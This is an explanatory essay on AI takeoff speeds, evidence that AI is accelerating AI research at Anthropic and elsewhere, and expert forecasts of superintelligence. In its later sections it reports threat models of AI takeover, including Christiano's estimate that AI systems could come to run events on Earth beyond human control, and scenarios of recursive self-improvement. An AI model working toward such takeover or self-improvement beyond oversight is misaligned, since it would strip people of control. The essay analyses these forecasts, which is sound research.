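In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge listed three ways the first superhuman intelligence might arise other than as a computer program. A large computer network might "wake up" together with its users, people might become superhumanly intelligent through close links with computers, or biologists might improve the brain itself. He called the use of computers to extend human thinking "intelligence amplification" and thought it a much easier route than pure AI because the hardest development problems are already solved in humans. He guessed that someone with a doctorate and a good workstation could already get full marks on any written intelligence test.

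On this route, better tools make people cleverer, which helps them build still better tools. This is Engelbart's loop, and Hanson's question about it still applies. Vinge thought the internet was progressing fastest and might bring about the singularity first. Three decades later, billions of people use the internet and it has helped research, but nobody has identified a network that thinks, and it is hard to say what would count as one.

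Vinge suggested that chess tournaments admit teams of people and computers, to find out what the combination could do. Organisers later held such tournaments, and in 2005 two amateurs with ordinary computers won one against teams that included grandmasters. As chess programs improved, the human partner came to add little. Intelligence amplification may likewise be a stage on the way to AI that ends when people no longer improve the machine's results.

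Direct links between brains and computers would have to get past the skull. Vinge estimated that a connection to the optic nerve might carry a million bits a second but would need a huge number of precisely placed electrodes. He suggested growing the connections in animal embryos. Breeding or genetically editing people to be cleverer would be slower still, because each generation takes at least twenty years to grow up and start improving the method. Clinics and universities would do much of this work and regulators would follow it, so outsiders would have plenty of warning. Vinge had hoped these routes would be safer than AI, but was no longer sure. One of his reviewers warned that enhancing individuals would create a "rather sinister elite".

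Vinge's list leaves out brain emulation, in which researchers scan a brain in detail and run a working copy on a computer. This is the kind of simulation Chalmers had in mind. A million fast copies of a good engineer could then improve the computers they ran on. Hanson considered this a likely route to the next acceleration. His book *The Age of Em* (2016) describes an economy of such copies that doubles about every month.

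In 2024 researchers published a wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. A human brain has about 600,000 times as many, and a wiring diagram alone doesn't show how each cell behaves. Progress towards emulation would therefore probably be visible for years in published scans of larger and larger brains, though the takeoff could still be sharp once the first human copy worked. But Vinge distinguished a mind that only thinks faster, which he called "weakly superhuman", from one that thinks more deeply. He asked whether a dog's mind running at very high speed for a thousand years would ever arrive at a human insight.

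### How fast is a slow takeoff?

The alternative to all these sharp transitions is that AI transforms the economy step by step. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher then at OpenAI, gave this view its standard form in *Takeoff speeds* (2018). He defined a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles in a single year.

His main reason was that a slightly worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself, so somebody will probably build it first. An AI slightly worse than a transformative one would already be enormously valuable. He expected an AI that could make the economy grow by 50 per cent a year to appear years before one that could make it grow by 100 per cent.

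The word "slow" is misleading. AI Impacts compares Christiano's definition with Bostrom's, in which a slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. Much of what Christiano calls slow would be moderate for Bostrom. World output now doubles about every twenty years, growing 3.5 per cent a year. Doubling in four years would require growth of 19 per cent a year. China's economy took about seven years to double even in its fastest-growing decades.

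*A slow takeoff might still look fast* contains an example that shows how abrupt this would feel. Suppose that AI can replace people at any work and that its output triples every year. Set human output at 100 and, for simplicity, keep it there:

| Year | AI output at the start | Total at the start | Growth during the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 101 | 2% |
| 2 | 4 | 104 | 7% |
| 3 | 11 | 111 | 20% |
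| 4 | 33 | 133 | 50% |
| 5 | 100 | 200 | 100% |

Output almost doubles in the first four years, and ordinary growth in human output would take it past double, so this takeoff barely counts as slow. Even so, the economy would go from unremarkable growth to doubling annually within four years. If AI output quadrupled each year, the economy would grow by only about half in the four years before its first one-year doubling, and the takeoff would count as fast. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) considers a century of technological progress in a few years possible, and that could happen in either case.

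Yudkowsky instead expects growth to stay near its usual rate until a superintelligence suddenly takes over, so output would give no warning. Kokotajlo has argued that people could lose control of events well before growth accelerates, and that output is a poor way to define takeoff. Their objection has force because Christiano's definition measures how quickly society changes, while an intelligence explosion is a change in how quickly AI improves. If a company keeps its best systems for research, or if other businesses take years to adopt them, AI could improve very fast while output hardly changes. The race ending of *AI 2027* is almost certainly a fast takeoff by Christiano's definition, since growth becomes about thirty times faster within a few years.

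The case for a gradual transition is strongest if AI that is not quite good enough is still almost as useful as AI that is. That seems right for much ordinary work, where a cheaper, slightly worse product usually finds buyers. It is less clear for AI research, where the last tasks that still need people can hold up all the others, so automating them could suddenly make research much faster.

| Route | What feeds back into what | One turn of the loop | Where it would happen | What outsiders could see |
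|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-rewriting program | Programming skill into the program's own code | Minutes to days | One team's computers | Perhaps nothing until it acts |
| Automated research in one company | AI researchers into better AI software | Days to months | A company's data centres | New products, leaks, official reports |
| The same, plus chip design | Better AI into better chips, which run more AI | Months to a few years | AI companies, chip designers and manufacturers | New chips, orders for equipment |
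| Full loop with factories | AI and robots into more factories, chips and power | Years at first, then perhaps months | Industrial zones in many countries | Building sites, mining, electricity use |
| Networks of people and computers | Better tools into better tool-makers | Months to years | Everywhere | Faster spread of ideas, higher-level jobs automated |
| Human enhancement | Cleverer people into better methods of enhancement | Years for implants, decades for breeding | Clinics and laboratories | Trials, published results, unusual people |
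| Brain emulation | Copied researchers into faster computers and more copies | Years before the first copy, then perhaps weeks | Scanning laboratories, then data centres | Published scans of ever-larger brains |

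## Is AI already speeding up its own development?

Most of what the public knows about AI's role in AI research comes from companies that sell AI. The main exception is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November 2026. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had been a year or two earlier, and that AI was probably the main reason. But Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so readers have to take much of this on trust.

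### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working on the study from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and saw data that companies normally keep secret. Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's list of the data, which includes test scores for unreleased models, training compute, past gains in algorithmic efficiency, headcount, the amount of code written and spending on AI agents. Anthropic withheld information in a few cases because it judged it too sensitive to share. METR took no money from Anthropic but accepted free use of Anthropic's models for the analysis.

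The main measurement uses the AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. At that rate, the scores rise about as much in one year as they used to in two.

| Estimate | Pace compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models on the AECI | 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
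| The same, with other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement for October 2026 | About 2, but 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

The second row matters as much as the first row's confidence interval, because it shows that the acceleration almost disappears under some defensible analyses of the scores.

Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that Anthropic's own estimate, in the technical document for its Haiku 5.5 model, was lower, at 1.7. It says METR reached a higher figure by including models that Anthropic had not yet released. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* mentions three recent ones, whose training ended between July and October. Three is a small number, so the next few models could change the trend considerably.

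METR offers two explanations for why the figure is lower across all developers. Anthropic may have understated its earlier scores, in which case 1.9 exaggerates the acceleration. Or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models, in which case Anthropic's scores may be the better guide.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Before this study, Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* had suggested that the jump in ability with Mythos Preview might come partly from an unusually large model, and might therefore be temporary. If compute grew no faster than before, the other sources of progress must have sped up by more than the total. Suppose that half of the old pace came from growing compute and half from better methods. For the total to rise from 1 to 1.9 while compute's contribution stays at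 0.5, the contribution from better methods has to rise from 0.5 to 1.4, which is nearly threefold.

METR guessed that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80 per cent. If Anthropic is moving at 1.9 times its old pace, removing 80 per cent of the 0.9 gain would leave it at about 1.18 times, so AI would be making it about 1.6 times as fast as it would otherwise be. The same calculation gives 2.1 for a pace of 3, the upper figure that would not surprise METR. METR thought that other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025, when the acceleration began.

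METR saw no sign that algorithms, computing power or data would become a serious bottleneck in the next twelve months. But it said it was not confident in this assessment, and its understanding of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the study as more detailed information arrived. A doubled pace also does not show that the acceleration could sustain itself, which is the question behind Cunningham and colleagues' threshold of about 15 per cent more research effort per ECI point.

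METR also listed reasons it might be wrong. The AECI consists of well-specified tasks that a program or another model can grade, so progress on messier work may have sped up less. Anthropic may also have improved unusually slowly between 2023 and 2025, which would make later progress look faster by comparison. On the other hand, some growth rates had risen again recently, and the AECI had sometimes grown more slowly than the models' effect in the real world. METR's staff had thought a large acceleration unlikely, because research usually gets harder and AI depends so much on computing power. Most of those who worked on the study changed their minds after seeing the data, but they still disagreed with one another.

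### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic had the right to delete any non-public information from the published text. METR could disclose that Anthropic had made deletions and say whether its conclusions depended on the deleted parts. METR had written about a hundred pages, and its conclusions did depend on the deleted parts.

Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the deletions in a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said the details of what was driving the speed-up were commercially sensitive and would show other developers how to go faster. The second reason is reasonable for someone who thinks AI is already improving too fast. It is also convenient, because outsiders would need largely the same details to check the claim.

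Zvi takes METR to be implying that the hidden evidence is stronger than the published evidence. That may be so, but METR also wrote that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to fit it together. Publishing everything might therefore have made the argument better informed without settling it.

In its public risk report of August, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research a good deal but had not yet doubled the pace. METR also read the private version, and *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how the two versions differ. The private version gave a central estimate of just under a twofold speed-up. Anthropic thought this estimate more likely to be too high than too low, but added that its overall speed-up might plausibly exceed twofold. METR calculated from the private figures that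 one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97 times.

The difference between 1.97 and 2 matters mainly because Anthropic attached importance to AI doubling its pace. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on the same day as the main study, agreed that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but said they might plausibly have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold by then. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR also said that the public document "overall understates" the acceleration. Ajeya Cotra of METR, describing her colleagues' study, went further and wrote that Anthropic seemed to have already crossed its "dramatic acceleration" threshold.

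In May, METR (2026) had already reviewed the February edition of the same document and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey, which METR considered weak evidence because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing. METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before it could do all of the work itself.

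Chan and Huamani note in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that Anthropic's coming share offering could be the largest ever. This gives the company a reason to appear to be making rapid progress, but also a reason to appear safe. In August, it published the more reassuring wording.

### Faster workers, slower companies

Employees usually report much larger gains than METR found for the company. This doesn't have to mean that anyone is exaggerating.

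Suppose that a research project takes 100 days. People spend half of them writing code, and the other half waiting for experiments, discussing the results and deciding what to try next. AI then makes the coding ten times faster and changes nothing else:

50 / 10 + 50 = 55 days

100 / 55 ≈ 1.8

If a 100-day project includes fifty days of programming and AI makes the programming ten times as fast, the project takes 55 days, so the company finishes it only about 1.8 times as fast. Even if AI wrote the code instantly, the gain would be only twofold. To get beyond that, the company has to speed up the other fifty days of work, which now make up more than nine-tenths of the project.

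In October, according to The Indian Express, employees who used Anthropic's most capable internal model estimated that they were, on average, around 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. They had reported half that a few months earlier with an older model. METR considered these informal polls very weak evidence, partly because people had put little effort into their answers. But a twelvefold gain for workers is compatible with a twofold gain for the company. If AI makes 55 per cent of the work twelve times faster and leaves the rest unchanged, the work as a whole goes about twice as fast.

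People are also poor judges of their own speed. In a randomised trial by METR (2025), experienced software developers took 19 per cent longer to complete tasks when they could use AI, although they thought it was making them faster. The 19 per cent figure is out of date because the tools of early 2025 were much worse than those of late 2026, but the trial is still a reason to distrust people's own estimates of how much faster AI makes them.

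Another reason for the gap is that people do more of a task when it gets faster. A researcher who used to make one chart may now make ten in the same time, though perhaps only one of them is worth making.

A claim such as "four times as productive" therefore needs a definition. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* proposes a demanding one for the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported with Mythos Preview. By this definition, Anthropic would be equally happy to keep its AI or to give it up and have every technical employee work four times as fast, in meetings and thinking as well as in coding. The article considers a gain that large very unlikely, and says that good evidence for it would radically shorten its author's timelines.

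A more favourable argument is based on the amount of code engineers produce. Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its engineers merged about eight times as much code each day as in earlier years. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, assumed that a line of code was still worth as much as before and found that this increase more than doubled a researcher's total output in every standard economic model he tried. In one common model, total output is multiplied by 8 raised to the power of coding's share of the work. Output therefore doubles if coding is one third of the work, and is multiplied by 2.8 if coding is half.

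Kwa's colleagues at METR did not all agree with him, and his assumption about quality is the weak point. Anthropic acknowledged in *When AI builds itself* that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the true productivity gain. Even if Kwa is right, a researcher who produces twice as much still has to share the same chips with everyone else, so the company would gain less than double.

### The companies' own measures

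The other figures below all come from the companies themselves. Anthropic released the June figures days after filing to sell shares, and Tom's Hardware points out that nobody had audited them.

| Company | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Share of its merged code that Claude writes | More than 80% in May 2026 |
| Anthropic | Claude's success on the hardest, least-specified coding tasks | 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months |
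| Anthropic | How much faster Claude can make a piece of training code | About 3 times in May 2025, about 52 times in April 2026 |
| Anthropic | Share of its AI research that Claude "leads" | Under 1% in February 2026, 26% in August |
| OpenAI | Length of real research task that AI completes 80% of the time | About 16 minutes in autumn 2026, after an adjustment by Ramez Naam |
| Google | The same | About 9 minutes |

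The share of research that Claude "leads" under human supervision, 26 per cent, sounds closest to recursive self-improvement. Anthropic announced the figure in September and said that its own models had done the rating, so it depends on Claude's judgement of its own role. Even if the figure is accurate and that 26 per cent of the work now takes no time at all, research as a whole would go only 1 / 0.74, or about 1.35 times, as fast. The rest of any doubling in speed would have to come from AI helping people with work that they still lead. This fits what Anthropic's staff told METR, that AI mostly speeds up research by assisting people, with some signs that fully autonomous work would soon become more important.

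The 52-fold improvement in the training code is enormous, but it comes from the kind of task that suits AI best, where each attempt is quick and is scored by timing the code.

Anthropic's measures are also becoming less useful. Benzinga (2026) reports that in August the company lowered its confidence that AI had not yet doubled its research speed, because its most concrete tests had begun to saturate. Once a model passes nearly every task in a test, even a much better model cannot score noticeably higher. On 20 November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) similarly concluded in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models' abilities relevant to AI research were growing fast and getting harder to measure.

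### Nine minutes at Google, sixteen at OpenAI

The figures from OpenAI and Google look very different from the rest of the table, and Naam bases an argument on them. In September, OpenAI published its AI's monthly success rates from January to July on tasks set by its own researchers, and Naam read them as showing no real upward trend. In November, OpenAI published a longer series with a revised method. Naam's *The Real World vs the Graphs* still concludes that AI does far worse at real research than the benchmarks suggest.

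Naam compares estimates of the longest tasks, measured in human working time, that AI can complete four times in five. On METR's test tasks, the limit for Mythos Preview in early 2026 was about four hours. This limit doubles with every five points on the ECI, according to a common rule of thumb, so the newest models should now manage much longer tasks. On real work, the limit was nine minutes at Google and sixteen at OpenAI, and the OpenAI figure already allows for ambiguous or impossible tasks and broken tools. Naam calculates that estimates based on the ECI are 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too long for Google, and that the original forecast in *AI 2027* is more than 100 times too long.

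Part of this gap arises because METR's task lengths are the times that a generally skilled programmer would need, while someone who knows the particular program well may be up to ten times faster. If the full factor of ten applied at OpenAI, the unexplained gap would shrink from 33-fold to about threefold. Naam knows about this and thinks the remaining gap is still important. It presumably exists because research problems are messier than benchmark tasks, which are chosen so that a machine can mark them. METR saw the same effect in 2025, when it gave an AI agent a small set of real programming tasks. The agent's code often passed all the automatic tests but very rarely passed human review.

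Even a short horizon is compatible with a large speed-up, however. Take a task that would occupy a researcher for an hour, and an AI that gets it right only half the time, so the task is well beyond its 80 per cent horizon. If it takes five minutes to explain the task and check the answer, the researcher spends those five minutes every time and the full hour in half of the cases:

5 + 60 / 2 = 35 minutes

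With an assistant that fails on half its attempts, the researcher still finishes an hour-long task 1.7 times as fast on average if explaining the task and checking the answer take five minutes. If they take thirty minutes, the gain disappears. The speedup therefore depends a good deal on how quickly people can spot a bad answer, which the time horizon does not measure.

Naam's figures are therefore better evidence against forecasts that AI will soon work alone for weeks than against METR's finding that AI already helps people work faster. His second argument does bear on METR's finding. He accepts that Anthropic's progress has accelerated, but thinks much of this was the company catching up. He also cites Garicano and Imas, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but Anthropic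 may also have hired more people, bought more data or run more experiments. METR names such factors as one reason it might be overstating AI's effect.

The public indices partly support Naam. In September Epoch AI estimated that the best ECI score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. Between GPT-5 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 it rose from 150 to 167, or about 16 points a year, which is barely faster. The forecaster Peter Wildeford, whom Zvi quotes, replies that the companies' best models are unreleased and that the acceleration shows only when they are counted. That is true of Anthropic's data, but outsiders cannot check a lead that exists only inside companies.

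The speed of improvement matters more than the size of the gap. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings. If the horizon on real tasks doubled every four months, as it roughly has on benchmarks, AI would close the gap in about twenty months. If it doubled once a year, that would take about five years. Naam reports that OpenAI's horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the benchmarks would imply. Growth rates are the right thing to compare, but even at the benchmark rate the horizon would double only once in four months, and researchers may give AI harder tasks as it improves, which would hide some of the progress.

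### Which observations would decide it?

If AI has doubled the pace of research, public measures should show it before long, because companies eventually release their models or rivals release something as good. An ECI frontier that had grown at 14 points a year would grow at about 28, and the difference would be obvious within a year. If Anthropic was only catching up, growth in its scores should instead return to the industry's pace once it has caught up.

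OpenAI's series offers another test. A horizon of sixteen minutes in October 2026 would reach about two hours by October 2027 if it doubled every four months, and about half an hour if it doubled once a year. The comparison would be cleaner if OpenAI held back a fixed set of real tasks and tested each new model on them.

AI companies can less easily withhold evidence of discoveries made elsewhere. In August, Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush of METR examined public records of discoveries in computer security, mathematics and algorithms to see whether language models had sped up the rate of discovery. A lasting rise in new and useful algorithms would support the view that AI is speeding up research itself, while rising benchmark scores without such a rise would support Naam's view.

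McCandlish promised on 5 November that Anthropic would publish its own analysis of its pace within weeks. The analysis would be most useful if it dated every model by the end of its training. Dating older models by their release, but the newest ones by a point months before release, makes recent progress look faster than it was. Figures for staff, data and experiments over the same period would show how much of any acceleration could be due to AI rather than to changes in those factors.

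The most direct evidence would come from a randomised experiment inside a company, much like the one Cunningham and colleagues suggested with labour and chips. Anthropic or OpenAI could take its best AI away from randomly chosen research teams for a month or two, leave their staff and chips unchanged, and compare their progress with that of teams that kept it. METR's 2025 trial did something like this with single tasks. A trial with whole teams would also account for meetings, waiting and failed experiments. But a company that believes AI has doubled its pace would expect the teams without it to make half as much progress during the experiment.

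## When do forecasters now expect superintelligence?

On 10 November 2026, the AI Futures Project brought its forecast forward. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote that they all now expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. They define a superhuman AI researcher as AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also gave a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. Surveys of larger groups put comparable milestones in the 2040s or around 2050.

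### How the AI Futures Project gets 2027

From METR's estimates that Anthropic's pace had about doubled and that AI caused perhaps 80 per cent of the gain, Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI is speeding up progress 1.7-fold, which is five months ahead of *AI 2027*. They then estimated the arrival of a superhuman AI researcher in several ways:

| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's research taste (skill at choosing experiments) | July or September 2027 |
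| Extend the productivity gains that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI does at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in how much each ECI point adds to research speed | July or December 2027 |
| Use Tom Davidson's simple model of a software-driven explosion | Some time in 2027 |
| Keep only the simulations that match a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |

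The calculations from research taste, staff reports and automation levels leave out any further speed-up from AI, so they underestimate the pace of progress if the feedback loop strengthens. The calculation from staff reports may instead overestimate it, because people overestimate how much AI helps them. The ECI method gives December if those reports are accurate, and July if the whole speed-up has come in the past year. Davidson's model predicts superintelligence in about a year if there is a software-driven explosion, so it can't support the claim that there will be one.

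The dates agree fairly well, but this is less reassuring than it looks because every method except Davidson's relies on evidence from Anthropic, most of it from the last year or so. If Anthropic has had an unusually good year, nearly all the dates are too early for the same reason.

The speed-up also surprised the forecasters. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast, Kokotajlo's, had put the chance of a speed-up of 1.7 or more by November 2026 at under 4 per cent. Since that now seems to have happened, either the model was wrong or the measurement is. METR said that a pace of 1.3 would not have surprised it, and at that pace the same arithmetic gives a speed-up from AI of only about 1.2. The February date depends on the measurement being right, and the date comes from the few fast runs of a model that Lifland and colleagues now think was wrong. They looked for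 the reason but reached no strong conclusion.

In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) used one of these extrapolations in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* to forecast an earlier milestone, the automated coder. This is AI so useful that a company would rather lay off all its human programmers than stop using it. The three assumed that the extra speed AI gives programmers doubles at regular intervals. Kokotajlo's middle estimates were that AI made programmers twice as fast (an extra of 1), that the extra doubled every five months, and that an automated coder would mean a twentyfold speed-up (an extra of 19).

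log₂(19 / 1) ≈ 4.2 doublings, and 4.2 × 5 months ≈ 21 months

That gives May 2028. The date is September 2027 if programmers were already four times as fast, as Anthropic's staff said. It is May 2029 if they were only 1.2 times as fast, the top of the range METR found in a study that it thought understated the speedup.

Kokotajlo's and Lifland's medians have moved a lot. In April, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030, mainly because METR's time horizons were growing faster than they had thought. By August the medians were November 2027 and January 2030. Lifland's 80 per cent range in August ran from June 2027 to October 2070, which is so wide that a modest change in the probabilities can move the median by years.

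The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at less than 50 per cent, "but not so far under". If nobody slows down, he would be surprised, though not shocked, to see nothing close to one by the end of 2028. He worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome instead of a possibility.

### Christiano and Patel

Paul Christiano, whose 2018 essay became the standard statement of the gradual view of takeoff, gave three public lectures in November. Christiano (2026), in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, said that there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years and a meaningful risk within six to twelve months. By a takeover he meant that AI systems would run events on Earth as humans do now, and nobody could stop them. He thought the chance would be roughly even if developers built AI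 as quickly and easily as they could. He added that there is no quantitative model or set of comparable past events from which to calculate it.

These forecasts are about losing control, but they also bear on when superintelligence will arrive, since a system has to be very capable to take over. On Dwarkesh Patel's podcast, Christiano said there was "a reasonable chance" of AI much better than humans at almost everything within a year. *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (thezvi, 2026) quotes Patel's summary of this as a one in three chance of superintelligence able to overthrow the government, if there is no slowdown. By Christiano's 2018 definition, that would almost certainly be a fast takeoff, because world output is nowhere near doubling in four years.

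According to BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026), he argued partly from mathematics, where he said AI had produced more advances in October than the previous decade had. He asked what would happen if machine learning advanced in the same way. He granted that machine learning is messier and depends more on computing power, but noted that companies are also investing far more in automating it.

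Early in 2026, Patel would have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. He changed his mind over about three months. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) expects AI to match the best humans at AI research within a couple of years, possibly a couple of months, and to be at least as good as the best experts in every field by 2030. He calls this superintelligence, although the usual definition requires AI to far surpass the best experts.

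Patel recalls that in 2023 models could not reliably add four-digit numbers. By 2025 one could win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and in autumn 2026 OpenAI announced that a model had solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous problems with a million-dollar prize each. Toby Ord objected that there is very little evidence of AI asking powerful questions or opening new fields. Patel answers that AI research needs this less than mathematics does, because mathematicians want to understand why something is true, whereas an AI company mostly wants to know whether a change makes training cheaper or models smarter. But testing such a change in a leading model is still much slower than checking a proof.

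### What larger groups expect

Since 2016, AI Impacts has surveyed researchers who publish at leading AI venues. Its main question is about "high-level machine intelligence", which exists when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) describes the first survey, and Grace and colleagues reported the 2023 round in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). AI Impacts published the latest results in September 2026 in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*.

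| Fieldwork | Respondents | Year by which the chance reaches 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2059 or 2060 |
| October 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 |

Over eight years, the expected wait fell from 45 years to 18. The biggest change came between 2022 and 2023, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. But the survey also expanded from two publication venues to six in 2023, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, so a different mix of respondents may explain some of the change. The 2023 forecast, which assumed that science would continue undisrupted, gave a 10 per cent chance of such machines by 2027.

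Researchers in the latest survey gave a 50 per cent chance that machines could do every *occupation* by 2098, 56 years later than their date for every *task*. The gap makes little sense, because machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people can also do every job. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian account of the results, reports that the researchers who ran the survey do not know why the gap is so large. Until someone explains it, there is little reason to trust either date to within a decade or two.

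The Forecasting Research Institute runs a standing panel of AI experts and "superforecasters", people with unusually good records at predicting events. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers a survey held between 20 April and 11 May 2026. The survey defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, beats the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 per cent of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

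The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that, before 2100, most panellists would agree that AGI exists. Assuming they do, the median date was 2050, with a 25 per cent chance by 2039 and a 75 per cent chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave an 80 per cent chance, with a median date of 2047.

People often quote the 2050 date without its condition, which is that AGI arrives this century. The experts gave that an 80 per cent chance, so their overall probability reaches 50 per cent only when the conditional probability reaches 62.5 per cent (0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5), in the late 2050s. The same rough calculation gives a 20 per cent chance of AGI by 2039, so a typical panellist does not dismiss an early date.

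The question also depends on what the panel will agree on, and the panel may not agree until after superintelligence has arrived. On an earlier question with the same difficulty, the average expert thought that 23 per cent of panellists would say in 2030 that progress had been rapid. The Forecasting Research Institute first reported this as a 23 per cent chance of rapid progress, but someone sure that progress will be slow could still expect 23 per cent of panellists to call it rapid. The institute corrected the wording after criticism, according to an update to its *Introducing LEAP*.

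The forecasting website Metaculus lets anyone make predictions and change them at any time. In July 2026 its forecast was August 2028 for "weakly general AI", based on about 1,800 forecasters, and October 2032 for the "first general AI system", based on about 1,900. The later milestone's requirements include passing a long Turing test and assembling a model car from its parts, so an AI that excelled at research but could not control a robot would not meet it. Participation is voluntary, and people who follow AI closely are presumably more likely to take part.

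Interviews give a better idea of the reasons behind such numbers. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers from AI companies, universities and elsewhere in August and September 2025. Only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could recursively improve itself, but 16 expressed doubts that growth would be explosive. They mentioned computing power more often than any other limit. Fifteen distinguished having good research ideas from carrying them out, and often expected the ideas to be harder for AI.

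Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path from current methods to automated AI research, while academics more often saw major obstacles. One participant said academics who raised such scenarios risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot", whereas company researchers said their leaders encouraged the discussion. Participants also suggested that people who already believe in these scenarios tend to join the companies, and that companies need to impress investors. Field and colleagues invited 182 people and found ten of the 25 participants through personal networks and recommendations, so the proportions are weak evidence about researchers in general, and the reasons participants gave are more useful.

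### Doubts about current methods

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks and formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, expects machines to surpass people eventually. But in September 2026 the French outlet Alliancy reported that he did not consider large language models a viable path to human-level intelligence. He has long argued that text contains too little of what people and animals learn by watching and acting. He thinks a machine needs a model of the world to predict the effects of its actions and plan ahead.

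LeCun's objection is strongest for robots. An AI that surpasses humans at AI research would work almost entirely with text, code and numbers, so it could exist even if he is right about human-level intelligence in general. It might find the method he thinks is missing.

The psychologist Gary Marcus has argued for years that neural networks are unreliable on problems too different from their training examples, and that they need to be combined with explicit rules and symbols. The Spanish newspaper Expansión reported in September that he disputed that GPT-6 Astra was AGI. His objection applies more directly to research, which by definition involves something new. The mathematical results of 2026 count against a strong version of it, though proofs are a special case because a program can reject invalid ones. Marcus has a bet with Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, on whether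 AI will be able to do at least eight of ten difficult tasks by the end of 2027.

Researchers who doubt current methods do not always expect AGI to arrive late. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports an online poll of 103 AI researchers by the publication Cybernews in early October. In the poll, 52 per cent said that AGI required a fundamental breakthrough, but 66 per cent said that it existed already or would arrive within five years, so at least 18 per cent must have given both answers. The sample is small, and the poll used a looser definition of AGI than the Forecasting Research Institute did.

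### Why the dates are more than twenty years apart

| Forecast | When made | Milestone | Condition | Central date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | AI preferred to the best human AI researchers | No substantial deliberate slowdown | 2027 |
| Metaculus | July 2026 | "First general AI system" | None | 2032 |
| AI Impacts | December 2024 | Every task done better and more cheaply | No disruption to science | 2042 |
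| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | April to May 2026 | Panel agrees that AGI exists | It happens before 2100 | 2047 |
| The same, experts | April to May 2026 | Panel agrees that AGI exists | It happens before 2100 | 2050 |

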